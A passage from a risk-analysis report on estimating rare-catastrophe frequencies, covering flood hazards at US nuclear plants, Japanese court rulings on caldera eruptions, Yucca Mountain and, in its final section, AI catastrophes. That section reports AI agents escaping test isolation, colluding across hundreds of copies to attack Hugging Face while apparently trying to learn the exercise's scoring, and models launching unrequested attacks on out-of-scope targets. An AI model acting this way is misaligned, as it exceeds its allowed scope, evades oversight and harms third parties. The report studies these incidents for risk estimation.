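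According to EPRI's *External Flooding*, many plants' licences are still based on probable-maximum methods, but probabilistic methods are increasingly common for floods beyond the design basis. The American Nuclear Society has a standard for the newer approach, *Probabilistic Evaluation of External Flood Hazards for Nuclear Facilities* (2019). Guidance from the regulator, the NRC, has come more slowly. Its *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2024) requested comments on a revised guide to design-basis floods at new plants and a new guide to dam failures. In March 2026 the NRC published SHAC-F, a structured expert process for flood hazards adapted from the SSHAC process for earthquakes. Its developers had finished the manuscript in September 2021.

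### The Jocassee Dam and the Oconee plant

At Oconee in South Carolina, the owner's and the regulator's estimates of the frequency of a flood differed by a factor of more than 20. The three reactors stand beside the Keowee Dam, about 14 miles downstream of the 385-foot Jocassee Dam. If Jocassee failed, water would reach the plant in about five hours and disable the main safety equipment, and the reactors would depend on a separate shutdown building with its own generator and pumps. After a 1983 study predicted 4.71 feet of water, Duke, the owner, put 5-foot walls around the building's entrances. A 1992 study predicted up to 16.8 feet.

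*NRC Relicensing Crisis at Oconee Nuclear Station* (Mitman, 2021) recounts the dispute. Mitman had worked on the case as an NRC risk analyst, and wrote the report for Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, which were challenging Duke's application to run the plant into the 2050s. A 1984 study of the plant put the median frequency of dam failure at 1.4e-5 to 2.3e-5 per year, depending on the period of data used, and in 1995 Duke used 1.3e-5 per year. In 2006 the NRC penalised Duke for a missing cover in the flood wall. Duke appealed, which led NRC analysts to recheck the dam's failure frequency, and they estimated it at 1.8e-4 per year.

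The analysts documented a new failure-rate estimate in *Generic Failure Rate Evaluation for Jocassee Dam* (Vail, Ferrante and Mitman, 2010). They searched national databases for failures of dams over 50 feet high that were made wholly or partly of rockfill. Because Jocassee was a mature dam, they excluded failures during construction or within a few years of it. That left six failures in 21,490 dam-years, or 2.8e-4 per year. They also calculated a gamma-Poisson update with a prior based on 84 failures of large dams of all kinds. They gave this prior the weight of less than one failure, so the posterior mean was again 2.8e-4, with a 90% range from 1.3e-4 to 4.8e-4.

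That range covers only the uncertainty from having few failures. The estimate also depends heavily on which dams are judged similar to Jocassee, and the range does not include the uncertainty in that choice.

| What the analyst counts | Failures | Dam-years | Frequency (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vail and colleagues' selection | 6 | 21,490 | 2.8e-4 |
| Only the failures of pure rockfill dams | 2 | 21,490 | 9.3e-5 |
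| No failures at all (Jeffreys mean) | 0 | 21,490 | 2.3e-5 |
| All large dams built since 1900 | 84 | 260,960 | 3.2e-4 |

The second row matters because the analysts counted failures of mixed earth and rockfill dams but counted dam-years only for dams listed purely as rockfill. This mismatch makes their rate too high. The last row has no such mismatch and gives nearly the same rate as the first, which supports their figure, though for a broader class of dam.

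Duke's figure is harder to defend, because it is lower than the Jeffreys mean would be if no rockfill dam had ever failed. It is lower than the analysts' estimate partly because the 1984 study left out earthquakes and overtopping (water flowing over the top of the dam). But if the analysts had removed the two of their six failures that involved overtopping, their estimate would still have been 1.9e-4, about 14 times Duke's.

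The rest of the gap depends on whether Jocassee is much safer than an average dam. Duke told the NRC that a "sunny day" failure, one without a storm or earthquake, was not credible because of the dam's design, construction and regular inspections. Vail and colleagues replied that the databases lack consistent information on design or maintenance quality, so they could not call Jocassee better or worse than average.

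The data don't show that large dams fail less often, though they may get better care. In *Uncertainty Analysis for Large Dam Failure Frequencies Based on Historical Data*, Ferrante, Bensi and Mitman counted 139 failures in 512,745 dam-years among US dams over 40 feet high. The rate was 2.4e-4 per year for dams of 40 to 100 feet, 4.2e-4 for 100 to 200 feet and 5.8e-4 for 200 to 300 feet. For dams of 300 to 400 feet, like Jocassee, they found one failure in 4,708 dam-years, and they warned that accurate estimates above 200 feet are impossible. With one failure, the Jeffreys method gives a 90% range of 3.7e-5 to 8.3e-4 per year for the failure rate. Dams built between 1960 and 1980, as Jocassee was, had a lower rate of 1.4e-4 per year.

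Some dam failures also release less water than others, and a partial breach might not flood the plant. According to an internal NRC email, an early draft of a staff report estimated the frequency of all dam failures at 4e-4 per year and of "notable" (major or catastrophic) failures at 5e-5 per year. The lower figure was closer to what a flood PSA needs, but the staff removed it after reviewers found too little basis for it. The analysts could not justify the distinction between notable and ordinary failures.

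The flood frequency made a large difference to the PSA result. In Duke's analysis, a flood frequency of 1.3e-5 per year led to a core damage frequency of 5.9e-6, which implies a 45% chance of core damage per flood. Mitman keeps the 45% but uses the NRC's dam failure frequency, which gives a core damage frequency of 1.3e-4 per year, above the 1e-4 objective. He argues that the chance of core damage should be nearly 100%, because Duke had said that water over the walls would disable the shutdown building. That gives 2.8e-4, about three times Duke's total for all other accidents. His calculation does not account for flood protection added later.

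NRC staff did not need an exact frequency for the dam failure to require action. In 2009 they told Duke that the failure was credible and that the plant needed protection from a cautiously calculated flood. The NRC compared the failure with a large pipe break, for which plants must already have redundant cooling systems. It used a frequency of about 2e-6 per year for the pipe break, and even Duke's estimate for the dam failure was more than six times higher.

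Duke raised the walls to 7.5 feet in 2009, and in 2011 the NRC accepted a flood depth of 19.5 feet as the new basis for protection. Mitman says there is no record that Duke completed the work for that depth. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Agrees Modifications to South Carolina Nuclear Plant Adequate If Dam Fails* (2016) reports that Duke built or improved flood walls and moved some power lines and equipment, and that the NRC judged this adequate. Duke had recomputed the flood hazard in the meantime, so the two accounts may refer to different flood levels.

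Some other plants' risk assessments used the same low dam failure frequency as Oconee's. The NRC prepared a notice warning other owners that this estimate, which dated from the 1980s, might be too low.

### Fort Calhoun

Fort Calhoun, a single reactor beside the Missouri River in Nebraska, planned to stack sandbags on top of its floodgates. In 2010 NRC staff found that the tops were too small to hold enough sandbags to keep out four feet of water, and gave the plant a "yellow" finding, the second most serious of four grades. The owner disputed the risk estimate. According to MR Online, it calculated a 19% chance of core damage in floods of 1,010 to 1,010.8 feet above sea level and 23.9% in floods up to 1,014 feet. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC In Action* reports that workers then bought portable pumps and made new flood plates for levels up to 1,014 feet.

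The river flooded the site the following summer. World Nuclear News' *Flood alert lifted at Fort Calhoun* (2011) reports that the plant's emergency notification lasted from 6 June to 29 August, when the river fell below 1,004 feet. The reactor stayed safe, but it had been shut down for refuelling since April and was producing far less heat than a running reactor. The water also stayed below the disputed levels, so the flood did not test the new plates at those heights.

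The inspection is better evidence about the process than the flood is, because the staff found the weakness before the flood. The weakness was in the plant's defences, not in the estimated flood height. Even with a correct hazard curve, a plant with an unworkable sandbag plan would have had the wrong estimate of core damage frequency. The recomputation that began in 2012 would not by itself have revealed such a flaw, so owners and inspectors also had to check that the barriers worked.

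### The 2019 rule

After Fukushima the NRC also ordered every plant to keep portable pumps, generators and hoses for events beyond the design basis. In 2016 staff drafted a rule that would have made the order permanent and required owners to protect this equipment from the recomputed floods and earthquakes. On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove the protection requirement. Chairman Kristine Svinicki and commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright voted for the removal, and Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. The NRC published the final rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), in August.

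The majority held that a general requirement was not necessary for adequate protection of the public. Under the NRC's backfit rule, staff must then usually show that a new requirement for an existing plant would bring a substantial safety benefit that justifies its cost. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) explains that the majority relied on the 2012 request to ensure that each plant took any necessary action. Most of that work was already complete.

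The dissenters objected that the rule did not require owners to use the newer hazard data. Beyond Nuclear's *NRC Commissioners in Partisan Vote Slash Agency Rulemaking* quotes Baran as calling the outcome "a complete U-turn for NRC". Exchange Monitor's *Dem Senators Want Answers on NRC Post-Fukushima Safety Rule* reports that Democratic senators Tom Carper and Sheldon Whitehouse raised the same objection at an oversight hearing.

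Before the vote, some owners had not formally committed to their planned improvements because they expected the rule to require them. In February 2019 staff provisionally put 21 sites in a group that needed more information. By August they had moved all 21 to the group that needed no further action, after the owners supplied commitments, proof of completed work or new analysis. That group then had 47 sites, while eight were still under review and three had postponed the work. A commitment is weaker than a rule, but the NRC can turn it into a requirement.

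The majority's case-by-case approach also requires the flood's frequency, which the recomputation often did not provide. Suppose a flood would cause a $100 billion accident, the plant has 20 years left to run, and a $20 million wall would prevent the accident. If the flood has a frequency of 1e-4 per year, the wall avoids an expected loss of $200 million. At 1e-6 per year, it avoids $2 million. A probable maximum flood could have either frequency, so staff cannot tell from the flood height alone whether the wall is worth its cost.

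### Future climate

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) that the NRC mostly uses historical data instead of climate projections to assess natural hazards. It recommended that the NRC assess whether its licensing and oversight cover the added risk from climate change, plan how to close any gaps, and finish guidance on using climate projections. According to Government Executive (2024), NRC officials replied that the recommendations matched work already under way, and that existing conservatism and layers of protection gave reasonable assurance of safety. GAO answered that the NRC could not fully consider climate effects without using the best available information, including projections.

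The officials may be right about many plants, but nobody can measure a margin above a flood that has no assigned frequency. Warmer air also holds about 7% more moisture per degree Celsius, which raises the rainfall in a probable maximum storm. If the frequency of a damaging flood rose steadily from 1e-4 to 4e-4 per year over 40 years, the chance of at least one in that period would be about 1%, compared with 0.4% at the initial rate. Experts using the SHAC-F process could give such projections a weight in the hazard curve.

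## When no frequency can be defended: Japanese rulings on caldera eruptions

Engineers cannot protect a reactor from a large pyroclastic flow, though they can raise a wall against a higher flood. A pyroclastic flow is a current of gas, ash and rock, often hotter than 500°C, that moves at 50 to 100 km per hour and can cross hills and open water. The largest flows come from caldera-forming eruptions, in which a volcano expels so much magma that the ground above collapses into a basin, or caldera, that may be 20 km across.

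About 90,000 years ago, such an eruption at Mount Aso, on the island of Kyushu, sent flows as far as 160 km. The Ikata nuclear plant, on the neighbouring island of Shikoku, is 130 km from Aso. The Sendai plant, which is in southern Kyushu and not on the Sendai Plain in northern Japan, has five calderas within 160 km. Residents near both plants have asked courts to stop the reactors.

### The regulator's volcano guide

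The NRA, Japan's nuclear regulator, adopted a guide to volcanic hazards in 2013. Under the NRA's guide, an operator works through four steps:

1. List every volcano within 160 km that has erupted in the last 2.58 million years.
2. Keep those that have erupted in the last 11,700 years, and any others that might erupt again.
3. Judge for each one whether activity during the plant's life is sufficiently unlikely.
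4. If it is not, estimate the size of the eruption and judge whether anything that no design can withstand, such as a pyroclastic flow, is sufficiently unlikely to reach the plant.

A plant that fails both tests stands on an unsuitable site. The NRA gives no frequency for "sufficiently unlikely".

Even after passing review, the operator must monitor any volcano whose flows may have reached the site in the last 2.58 million years, watching for earthquakes, ground movement and changes in gas. It must also plan to shut down the reactor and remove the fuel if the readings change significantly. Removing the fuel could be the hard part, because used fuel normally has to cool in a pool for years before it can be transported.

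### The base rate

The geological record gives a fairly stable rate for Japan as a whole. Tatsumi and Suzuki-Kamata (2014), in *Cause and risk of catastrophic eruptions in the Japanese Archipelago*, analysed 447 eruptions from the last 120,000 years. They counted about 12 caldera-forming eruptions, or 0.10 per 1,000 years. A curve fitted to the eruption sizes gave 0.073 per 1,000 years. Treating these eruptions as a Poisson process, they calculated a 0.73% to 1.0% chance of a caldera-forming eruption in the next century.

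| Record | Eruptions | Frequency (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, last 120,000 years | about 12 | 1e-4 |
| Kyushu, last 120,000 years | 7 | 5.8e-5 |
| Kyushu, last 600,000 years, including somewhat smaller eruptions | 19 | 3.2e-5 |

The last row gives the lowest frequency for Kyushu, although it should give the highest because it includes smaller eruptions. Either eruptions have become more frequent or geologists have missed many of the older ones.

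A plant's safety assessment requires the eruption frequency of nearby volcanoes. If ten calderas share the national 1e-4 equally, each has a frequency of 1e-5 per year, or a 0.04% chance of erupting in 40 years. Dividing Kyushu's seven eruptions among the five calderas that figured in the Ikata case gives almost the same result, 1.2e-5. But the equal split only reflects a lack of knowledge about how frequency differs between calderas. Tatsumi and Suzuki-Kamata say they cannot identify which volcano will erupt next, although they think it is likely to be in central Kyushu.

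The frequency of a flow reaching Ikata is lower, because most of Aso's flows stopped well short of it. Aso has had four giant eruptions in about 270,000 years, and only the latest may have reached the plant. The Jeffreys mean is 1.5/270,000, or 5.6e-6 per year, if it did and 1.9e-6 if it did not. Either figure is far below Japan's objective of 1e-4 for core damage but above its 1e-6 objective for a large release, and a flow that overran the plant would probably cause both.

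### What volcanologists reject

The court dispute was mostly about whether examining the volcano could give a better estimate than this long-run average. Shikoku Electric, Ikata's owner, argued that Aso was not in a condition to produce a giant eruption. It relied partly on a theory that calderas go through stages, with explosive Plinian eruptions before the giant one and small eruptions after it, and said that Aso was in the final stage.

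The Hiroshima High Court examined the evidence at length in its 2018 decision, published by Courts of Japan. Critics of the stage theory had told the court that the theory only organised ash layers at two other calderas and had no physical explanation. The Aso eruption of 90,000 years ago did not even begin with a Plinian eruption.

Ground measurements also support Shikoku Electric's view less than they seem to. The floor of Aso's caldera has sunk since 1960, which suggests that magma is not accumulating. But many volcanologists think that most underground magma is a half-solid mush, which surveys have rarely detected. An injection of fresh hot magma could make the mush mobile again, and one model estimates that the chamber would overturn a few months to a few decades later.

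Few observations exist to test such models, because nobody has monitored a caldera-forming eruption of this size. Researchers at Kobe University (2018) found a lava dome of more than 32 cubic kilometres in Kikai, an undersea caldera south of Kyushu, and said that a large body of magma might now lie beneath it. They could not tell whether or when it would erupt.

Suppose half of all giant eruptions give a clear sign 40 years ahead and the other half give none. A survey that finds no sign then lowers the frequency only from 1e-5 to about 5e-6 per year. To reach 1e-7, the operator would have to show that surveys detect 99% of eruptions that far ahead, and no records exist to support that claim.

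### The rulings to 2018

| Date | Court | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Fukuoka High Court, Miyazaki branch | Halt Sendai 1 and 2 | Refused |
| December 2017 | Hiroshima High Court | Halt Ikata 3 | Granted until 30 September 2018 |
| September 2018 | Hiroshima High Court | Lift the 2017 order | Granted |
| June 2019 | Fukuoka District Court | Cancel the Sendai permits | Refused |
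| January 2020 | Hiroshima High Court | Halt Ikata 3 | Granted until the trial judgment |
| March 2021 | Hiroshima High Court | Lift the 2020 order | Granted |
| August 2025 | Fukuoka High Court | Cancel the Sendai permits | Refused |

The courts started from a 1992 Supreme Court judgment about an earlier Ikata reactor. Muranaka (2017) explains in *原発再稼働に関する訴訟* that the burden of proof in principle lies with the residents. But the government holds all the safety documents, so it must first show that its decision was reasonable. If it cannot, the court presumes it was unreasonable. Later courts adapted this rule to suits against power companies.

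In the Sendai case, the district court accepted in 2015 that volcanology supported the operator's assessment "to a certain extent", according to Kyushu Electric's summary of the decision. The appeal court found the guide unreasonable insofar as it assumed that anyone could predict the time and size of an eruption, but still refused to stop the reactors. The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom (2016), which protested against the decision, quotes the court's central test, that a court can only ask how much danger Japanese society accepts. The judges held that the post-Fukushima regulations reflected what society accepts about natural disasters. They concluded that the new standards could not be called unreasonable, according to The Japan Times' *High court upholds ruling endorsing restarts of Sendai reactors* (2016).

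In December 2017, the Hiroshima High Court started from the same doubt about prediction but reached the opposite result. Since nobody could show that a giant eruption at Aso was sufficiently unlikely, the court moved to the next step of the guide and assumed an eruption as large as the volcano's biggest. It held that Shikoku Electric had not ruled out flows reaching Ikata. Energy Voice reports that the judge called the NRA's approval "irrational". The court thought society might well tolerate such a remote risk, but it would not rewrite the guide to leave out eruptions that the NRA had included. CNIC reports that the company then asked the court to suspend the order and to cancel it.

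Three months later, NRA staff explained how they said they had always read the guide. On this reading, a giant eruption (more than a few tens of cubic kilometres) counts as sufficiently unlikely if the volcano is not about to have one and there is no concrete scientific evidence that it will during the plant's life. The staff argued that society must accept the risk because no other laws or disaster plans in Japan prepare for such an eruption.

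In September 2018, different judges of the Hiroshima High Court lifted the order, although they agreed with most of the 2017 reasoning. They again held that the guide was unreasonable to assume eruptions could be predicted, and that the NRA's note did not match the guide. They rejected Shikoku Electric's claim that the old Aso flow had missed the site. The company had found no deposits there, but only about 17 of the flow's estimated 270 cubic kilometres survive anywhere, and steep, wet ground preserves them badly. Its computer simulation used a program meant for small, dense flows from collapsing lava domes. The judges concluded that Ikata was an unsuitable site under the guide's own steps.

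The company still won because it could instead show that the plant posed no concrete danger to the residents. The judges measured danger by what society accepts. They noted that a repeat of the Aso eruption might kill more than 10 million people and that the state had no plans for one, yet most of the public did not treat this as a particular problem. They concluded that a reactor need not be safe against such an eruption unless someone showed reasonable grounds for expecting one during the plant's life.

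This puts the residents in a difficult position, because they lost for lack of evidence that an eruption should be expected, just after the court had found that volcanologists could not judge the chance of one over several decades. In the 2017 decision, the same ignorance had counted against the company.

The residents objected that the NRA requires operators to consider tornado winds with a frequency of 1e-5 per year and fires from aircraft crashes at 1e-7. The judges replied that a giant eruption differs because it could destroy the country, and that a society which saw it as a concrete danger would already have begun to prepare. One weakness of this answer is that a government may have no plan for an eruption because it can do little about one, but it can decide where reactors stand. Safety decisions should consider the harm the reactor would add. That may be small for people in the path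 of the pyroclastic flow, who would die anyway, but larger for survivors further away, who would face radioactive contamination as well as ash.

### Ash

Ash can reach plants that pyroclastic flows cannot, and analysts did calculate frequencies for ash. Shikoku Electric assumed 15 cm of ash at Ikata, based on a past eruption of the Kuju volcano. Its original simulations used an eruption volume of 2.03 cubic kilometres and put almost no ash on the site. After the NRA objected, the company used 6.2 cubic kilometres, and the simulation with the worst winds put 14 cm there. A geologist used ash layers in a nearby basin to estimate the frequency of ashfalls over 15 cm at 1.7e-5 to 2.5e-5 per year. The 2018 judges left giant eruptions out of the ash assessment too, and accepted 15 cm as cautious.

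Ash in the air can also clog the filters of the emergency diesel generators. The company calculated that a filter would clog in 1.9 hours at 33.4 milligrams per cubic metre, the concentration measured after the 1980 eruption of Mount St Helens, and that workers could change it in about an hour. A simulation of Mount Fuji's 1707 eruption gave about 1,000 milligrams per cubic metre at Yokohama in some cases. If clogging time is inversely proportional to concentration, a filter would last less than four minutes at that level. The NRA tightened its rules on ash in late 2017.

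### From the 2019 revision to 2026

In October 2018 the Hiroshima District Court refused to renew the Ikata ban and called the likelihood of a major eruption at Aso "very low", according to The Japan Times (2018). In June 2019 the Fukuoka District Court considered whether to cancel the Sendai permits. Fukuoka Now reports that the judge still had "doubt" about the guide but would not call it irrational without proof that a catastrophic eruption was possible.

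In December 2019 the NRA revised the guide to state that the assessment does not depend on accurate prediction and describes only the volcano's present condition. The revision also added the 2018 test for giant eruptions. NRA staff called the change a clarification, but it removed the inconsistency that the courts had criticised. For a giant eruption, the operator now has to show only that there is no evidence of one coming.

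The Hiroshima High Court stopped the Ikata reactor again in January 2020, at the request of three residents of Yamaguchi Prefecture. The Japan Times (2020) reports that a lower court had rejected their request because a big eruption was improbable during the reactor's life. Shikoku Electric had argued that operators would have enough warning to act, according to NucNet's *Concerns over safety in event of eruption at nearby Mount Aso*.

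The judges accepted that society tolerates the risk of the very largest eruptions, but held that this did not excuse the company from considering slightly smaller ones. An eruption of 20 to 30 cubic kilometres would be three to five times the size it had assumed when assessing ash. The decision dealt with a gap in the socially accepted risk approach, because an operator excused from considering the largest eruptions still has to prepare for the next size down, which is more frequent. The judges also criticised the company's search for an active fault near the plant.

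In March 2021 the court cancelled that order too, according to the decision published by Courts of Japan. It required the residents to show a concrete danger and would not presume one where specialists disagreed on the science. Because nobody could predict an eruption, the residents, who bore the burden of proof, were almost certain to lose.

Residents have since also lost at trial. The Oita District Court dismissed a suit against Ikata 3 in March 2024, and by April 2026 Courts of Japan had published the dismissal of another, in which most plaintiffs lived 40 to 140 km from the plant. On 27 August 2025 the Fukuoka High Court upheld the Sendai permits. The court supported the NRA's volcano guidelines, according to NucNet, and found no "intolerable shortfalls or mistakes" in the NRA's screening, according to The Japan Times. Fukuoka Now's *Fukuoka High Court Upholds Sendai Nuclear Plant Permits*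 describes the ruling as the first high court judgment on a permit issued under the post-Fukushima rules.

### The volcanic panel at Yucca Mountain

In the United States, the cut-off of 1e-8 per year for the Yucca Mountain repository forced the Department of Energy to estimate how often magma would reach the waste. The department convened ten experts, who reported in 1996.

The nearby volcanoes are small. Magma rises to them through dikes, thin vertical sheets that can be several kilometres long. Each expert decided which old volcanoes to count, how many had left no visible trace, whether the rate was constant, and how the chance of a new volcano varied across the map. The analysts then added up, over every part of the region,

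frequency of a new volcano there × probability that its dike reaches the repository

Suppose the region has five volcanoes per million years spread evenly over 2,500 square kilometres, which is 2e-9 per square kilometre per year. If a dike from anywhere within a 10-square-kilometre area would hit the repository, the frequency is 2e-8 per year. Analysts combined the experts' distributions with equal weights, much as a SSHAC panel does, and obtained a mean of about 1.5e-8 per year, with a 90% range from about 5e-10 to 5e-8.

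The mean was only 50% above the cut-off, so a modest change in the experts' assumptions could have removed volcanoes from the safety analysis, but the Department of Energy kept them in.

Most critics argued that the number was too low. NRC staff worked with a range of 1e-8 to 1e-7. Eugene Smith, a geologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, proposed that the volcanoes belonged to a longer belt above unusually hot mantle, where activity came in episodes and could increase again. Magnetic surveys also suggested that sediment hid volcanoes the panel had not counted. The Department of Energy convened a second panel in 2004 and drilled into several of the buried features, most of which were millions of years old and so added little to the recent rate.

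The American panel had no better means of predicting an eruption than Japanese volcanologists have, and the region it studied had produced only about eight volcanoes in the last million years or so. Kyushu has had a similar number of giant eruptions, seven in 120,000 years. A Japanese panel could have combined these with maps of how far the flows travelled, and given some weight to the possibility that Aso's present condition makes an eruption less likely. For Ikata, the mean frequency would probably have been between 1e-7 and 1e-5 per year. That is a wide range, but a judge could have compared it with the 1e-7 that the NRA applies to aircraft crashes.

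## Using these methods to estimate the frequency of AI catastrophes

An analyst estimating the frequency of AI catastrophes has about four years of records and no events, whereas a volcanologist studying Mount Aso has four giant eruptions in about 270,000 years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and includes both malfunctions of AI systems and misuse by people.

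### Four years without a catastrophe

With no catastrophes in four years of wide deployment, the Jeffreys formula gives 0.5/4, or 0.125 per year, with a 90% range from 5e-4 to 0.48. A frequency of 0.125 would mean a 46% chance of a catastrophe in the next five years. An analyst who used a constrained prior with a mean of 1e-3 per year would get a posterior mean of 9.9e-4. Four years without a catastrophe are only 1.6 times as likely at a frequency of 1e-3 as at 0.125, so the answer comes almost entirely from the prior.

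The count of zero depends on how a catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some AI risks already appeared to cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. If an analyst decided that AI's share of losses from fraud or cybercrime had passed $100 billion, the count would be one and the mean would triple to 0.375 per year.

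The unit of exposure is also unclear. Reactor-years work because reactors are fairly similar and their number changes slowly. An "AI-year" could be a year of one model, one running copy or one user. The choice affects the forecast for next year because the numbers of models, copies and users are growing at different rates.

| Growth of the chosen unit | Exposure over four years (first year = 1) | Exposure next year | Expected catastrophes next year |
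|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Doubles every year | 15 | 16 | 0.53 |
| Grows tenfold every year | 1,111 | 10,000 | 4.5 |

The last figure is absurd, but it follows from the same formula and the same zero.

The systems have changed too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, the best-known model of May 2024, solved 12.5% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark. By October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Years of safe operation by weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones, much as young pipes are to old ones. But counting only the latest year would give T = 1 and a mean frequency of 0.5 per year.

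### No ancient record and no physical limit

Geologists extended the flood and earthquake records by thousands of years. AI catastrophes have no equivalent record, so people reason from analogies. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a study that compared two groups of forecasters. The "concerned" group gave weight to more intelligent species having driven less intelligent ones extinct. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Each analogy implies a different base rate, and nobody has data to choose between them.

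The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that human extinction from AI is too unlike any past event for analysts to infer its probability, and that no theory exists from which to deduce that probability. This objection is weaker for smaller catastrophes. Past cyberattacks are on record, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on their frequency.

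At Yucca Mountain, the strength of rock capped the tail of the hazard curve. Nobody knows a comparable limit on the harm an AI system could do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries. All five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers cannot yet give such guarantees, because a system's internal logic comes from training and nobody has a complete blueprint of it.

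### Incidents as precursors

Counting precursors is more promising. Analysts already estimate the frequency of some large reactor leaks from the rate of small ones, and they could estimate the frequency of large unauthorized attacks by AI systems from the rate of small ones.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking exercise broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercise was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu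 Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident.

If all five incidents fall within the first nine months of 2026, the Jeffreys mean is 5.5/0.75, or 7.3 per year, with a 90% range from about 3 to 13. This range is far tighter than any estimated from a zero count. The analyst then has to multiply the rate by the chance that such an incident becomes a catastrophe.

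| Chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe | Catastrophes per year |
|---|---|
| 8% (Jeffreys mean for none in five) | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 1e-4 | 7e-4 |
| 1e-6 | 7e-6 |

Nobody has the evidence to choose between the rows. The five incidents cannot provide it, because using them alone gives a higher frequency than ignoring precursors.

Researchers can measure some parts of the missing probability. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). These rates measure how often an attack starts. An analyst would also need the chances that the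 attack goes unnoticed, that it reaches something whose failure could kill many people, and that nobody stops it in time. There is a little evidence on the first of these. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

The count also has weaknesses. It is probably too low because it includes only incidents that companies or their victims noticed and disclosed, just as a count of floods from surviving deposits misses some floods. Most of the incidents happened during tests with faulty isolation, and companies have since changed their procedures. The 700 agents at Hugging Face count as only one event because they shared a model, a task and a flaw in their confinement.

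### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the component failure rates in a PSA have no direct equivalent for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators and breakers with known failure rates, but they cannot divide a neural network in that way. A developer may also retrain the system, and the system may fail in ways that no designer anticipated.

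Wisakanto and colleagues keep the structure of the method but drop the component rates. Assessors list a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and place the likelihood and severity of each path in bands that are typically an order of magnitude wide. A workbook combines the bands into a report card. Likelihood depends on three factors: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The bands reflect the uncertainty in each estimate, but that uncertainty grows when the factors are multiplied. If each factor could be anywhere in a tenfold band, the product could be anywhere in a thousandfold band.

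Murray, Quarks and colleagues went further and put distributions on every step of nine types of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each type they multiply four quantities:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

They divided the probability of success into stages such as gaining access and moving through the network, using the standard MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The attacker must succeed at every stage in the model. To allow for dependence, each stage's probability is conditional on success at the previous one. They first used threat reports and case studies to set a baseline without AI, then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty.

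For one scenario, ransomware against small firms, nine of the 43 human experts the team approached gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, and the process can take weeks or months. The team therefore also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity specialists for all nine scenarios.

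The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower than the human ones. These gaps multiply, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

In the models, AI at the level of late 2025 raised expected yearly losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing. Losses fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Part of that fall is an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their baseline is also uncertain, because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often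 don't disclose attacks.

### Adversaries and shared causes

Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for a system's weakest point. Suppose a system has ten weak points, nine with a 1% chance of letting an attack through and one with a 50% chance. A hazard that strikes one of them at random gets through 5.9% of the time, while an attacker who knows the system gets through 50% of the time. The attacker also adapts when the defender repairs the worst weak point, so a frequency estimated from last year's attacks goes out of date faster than one for earthquakes. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Cl0p ransomware group, which used to encrypt victims' files as well as steal them but now increasingly only steals them. An AI system that pursued a goal its developers did not intend would raise the same difficulty, since it could search for a weak point that the analyst missed.

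Assuming that failures are independent is even less safe here than it was for the pumps at Blayais. If 100 companies each run a different system with a 1% yearly chance of a dangerous failure, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is negligible. If they all run copies of one model, and the failure comes from a flaw in that model, the chance is 1%. Two safeguards that a developer trained in the same way could also fail together. Touzet and colleagues report that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence.

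### Panels of language models

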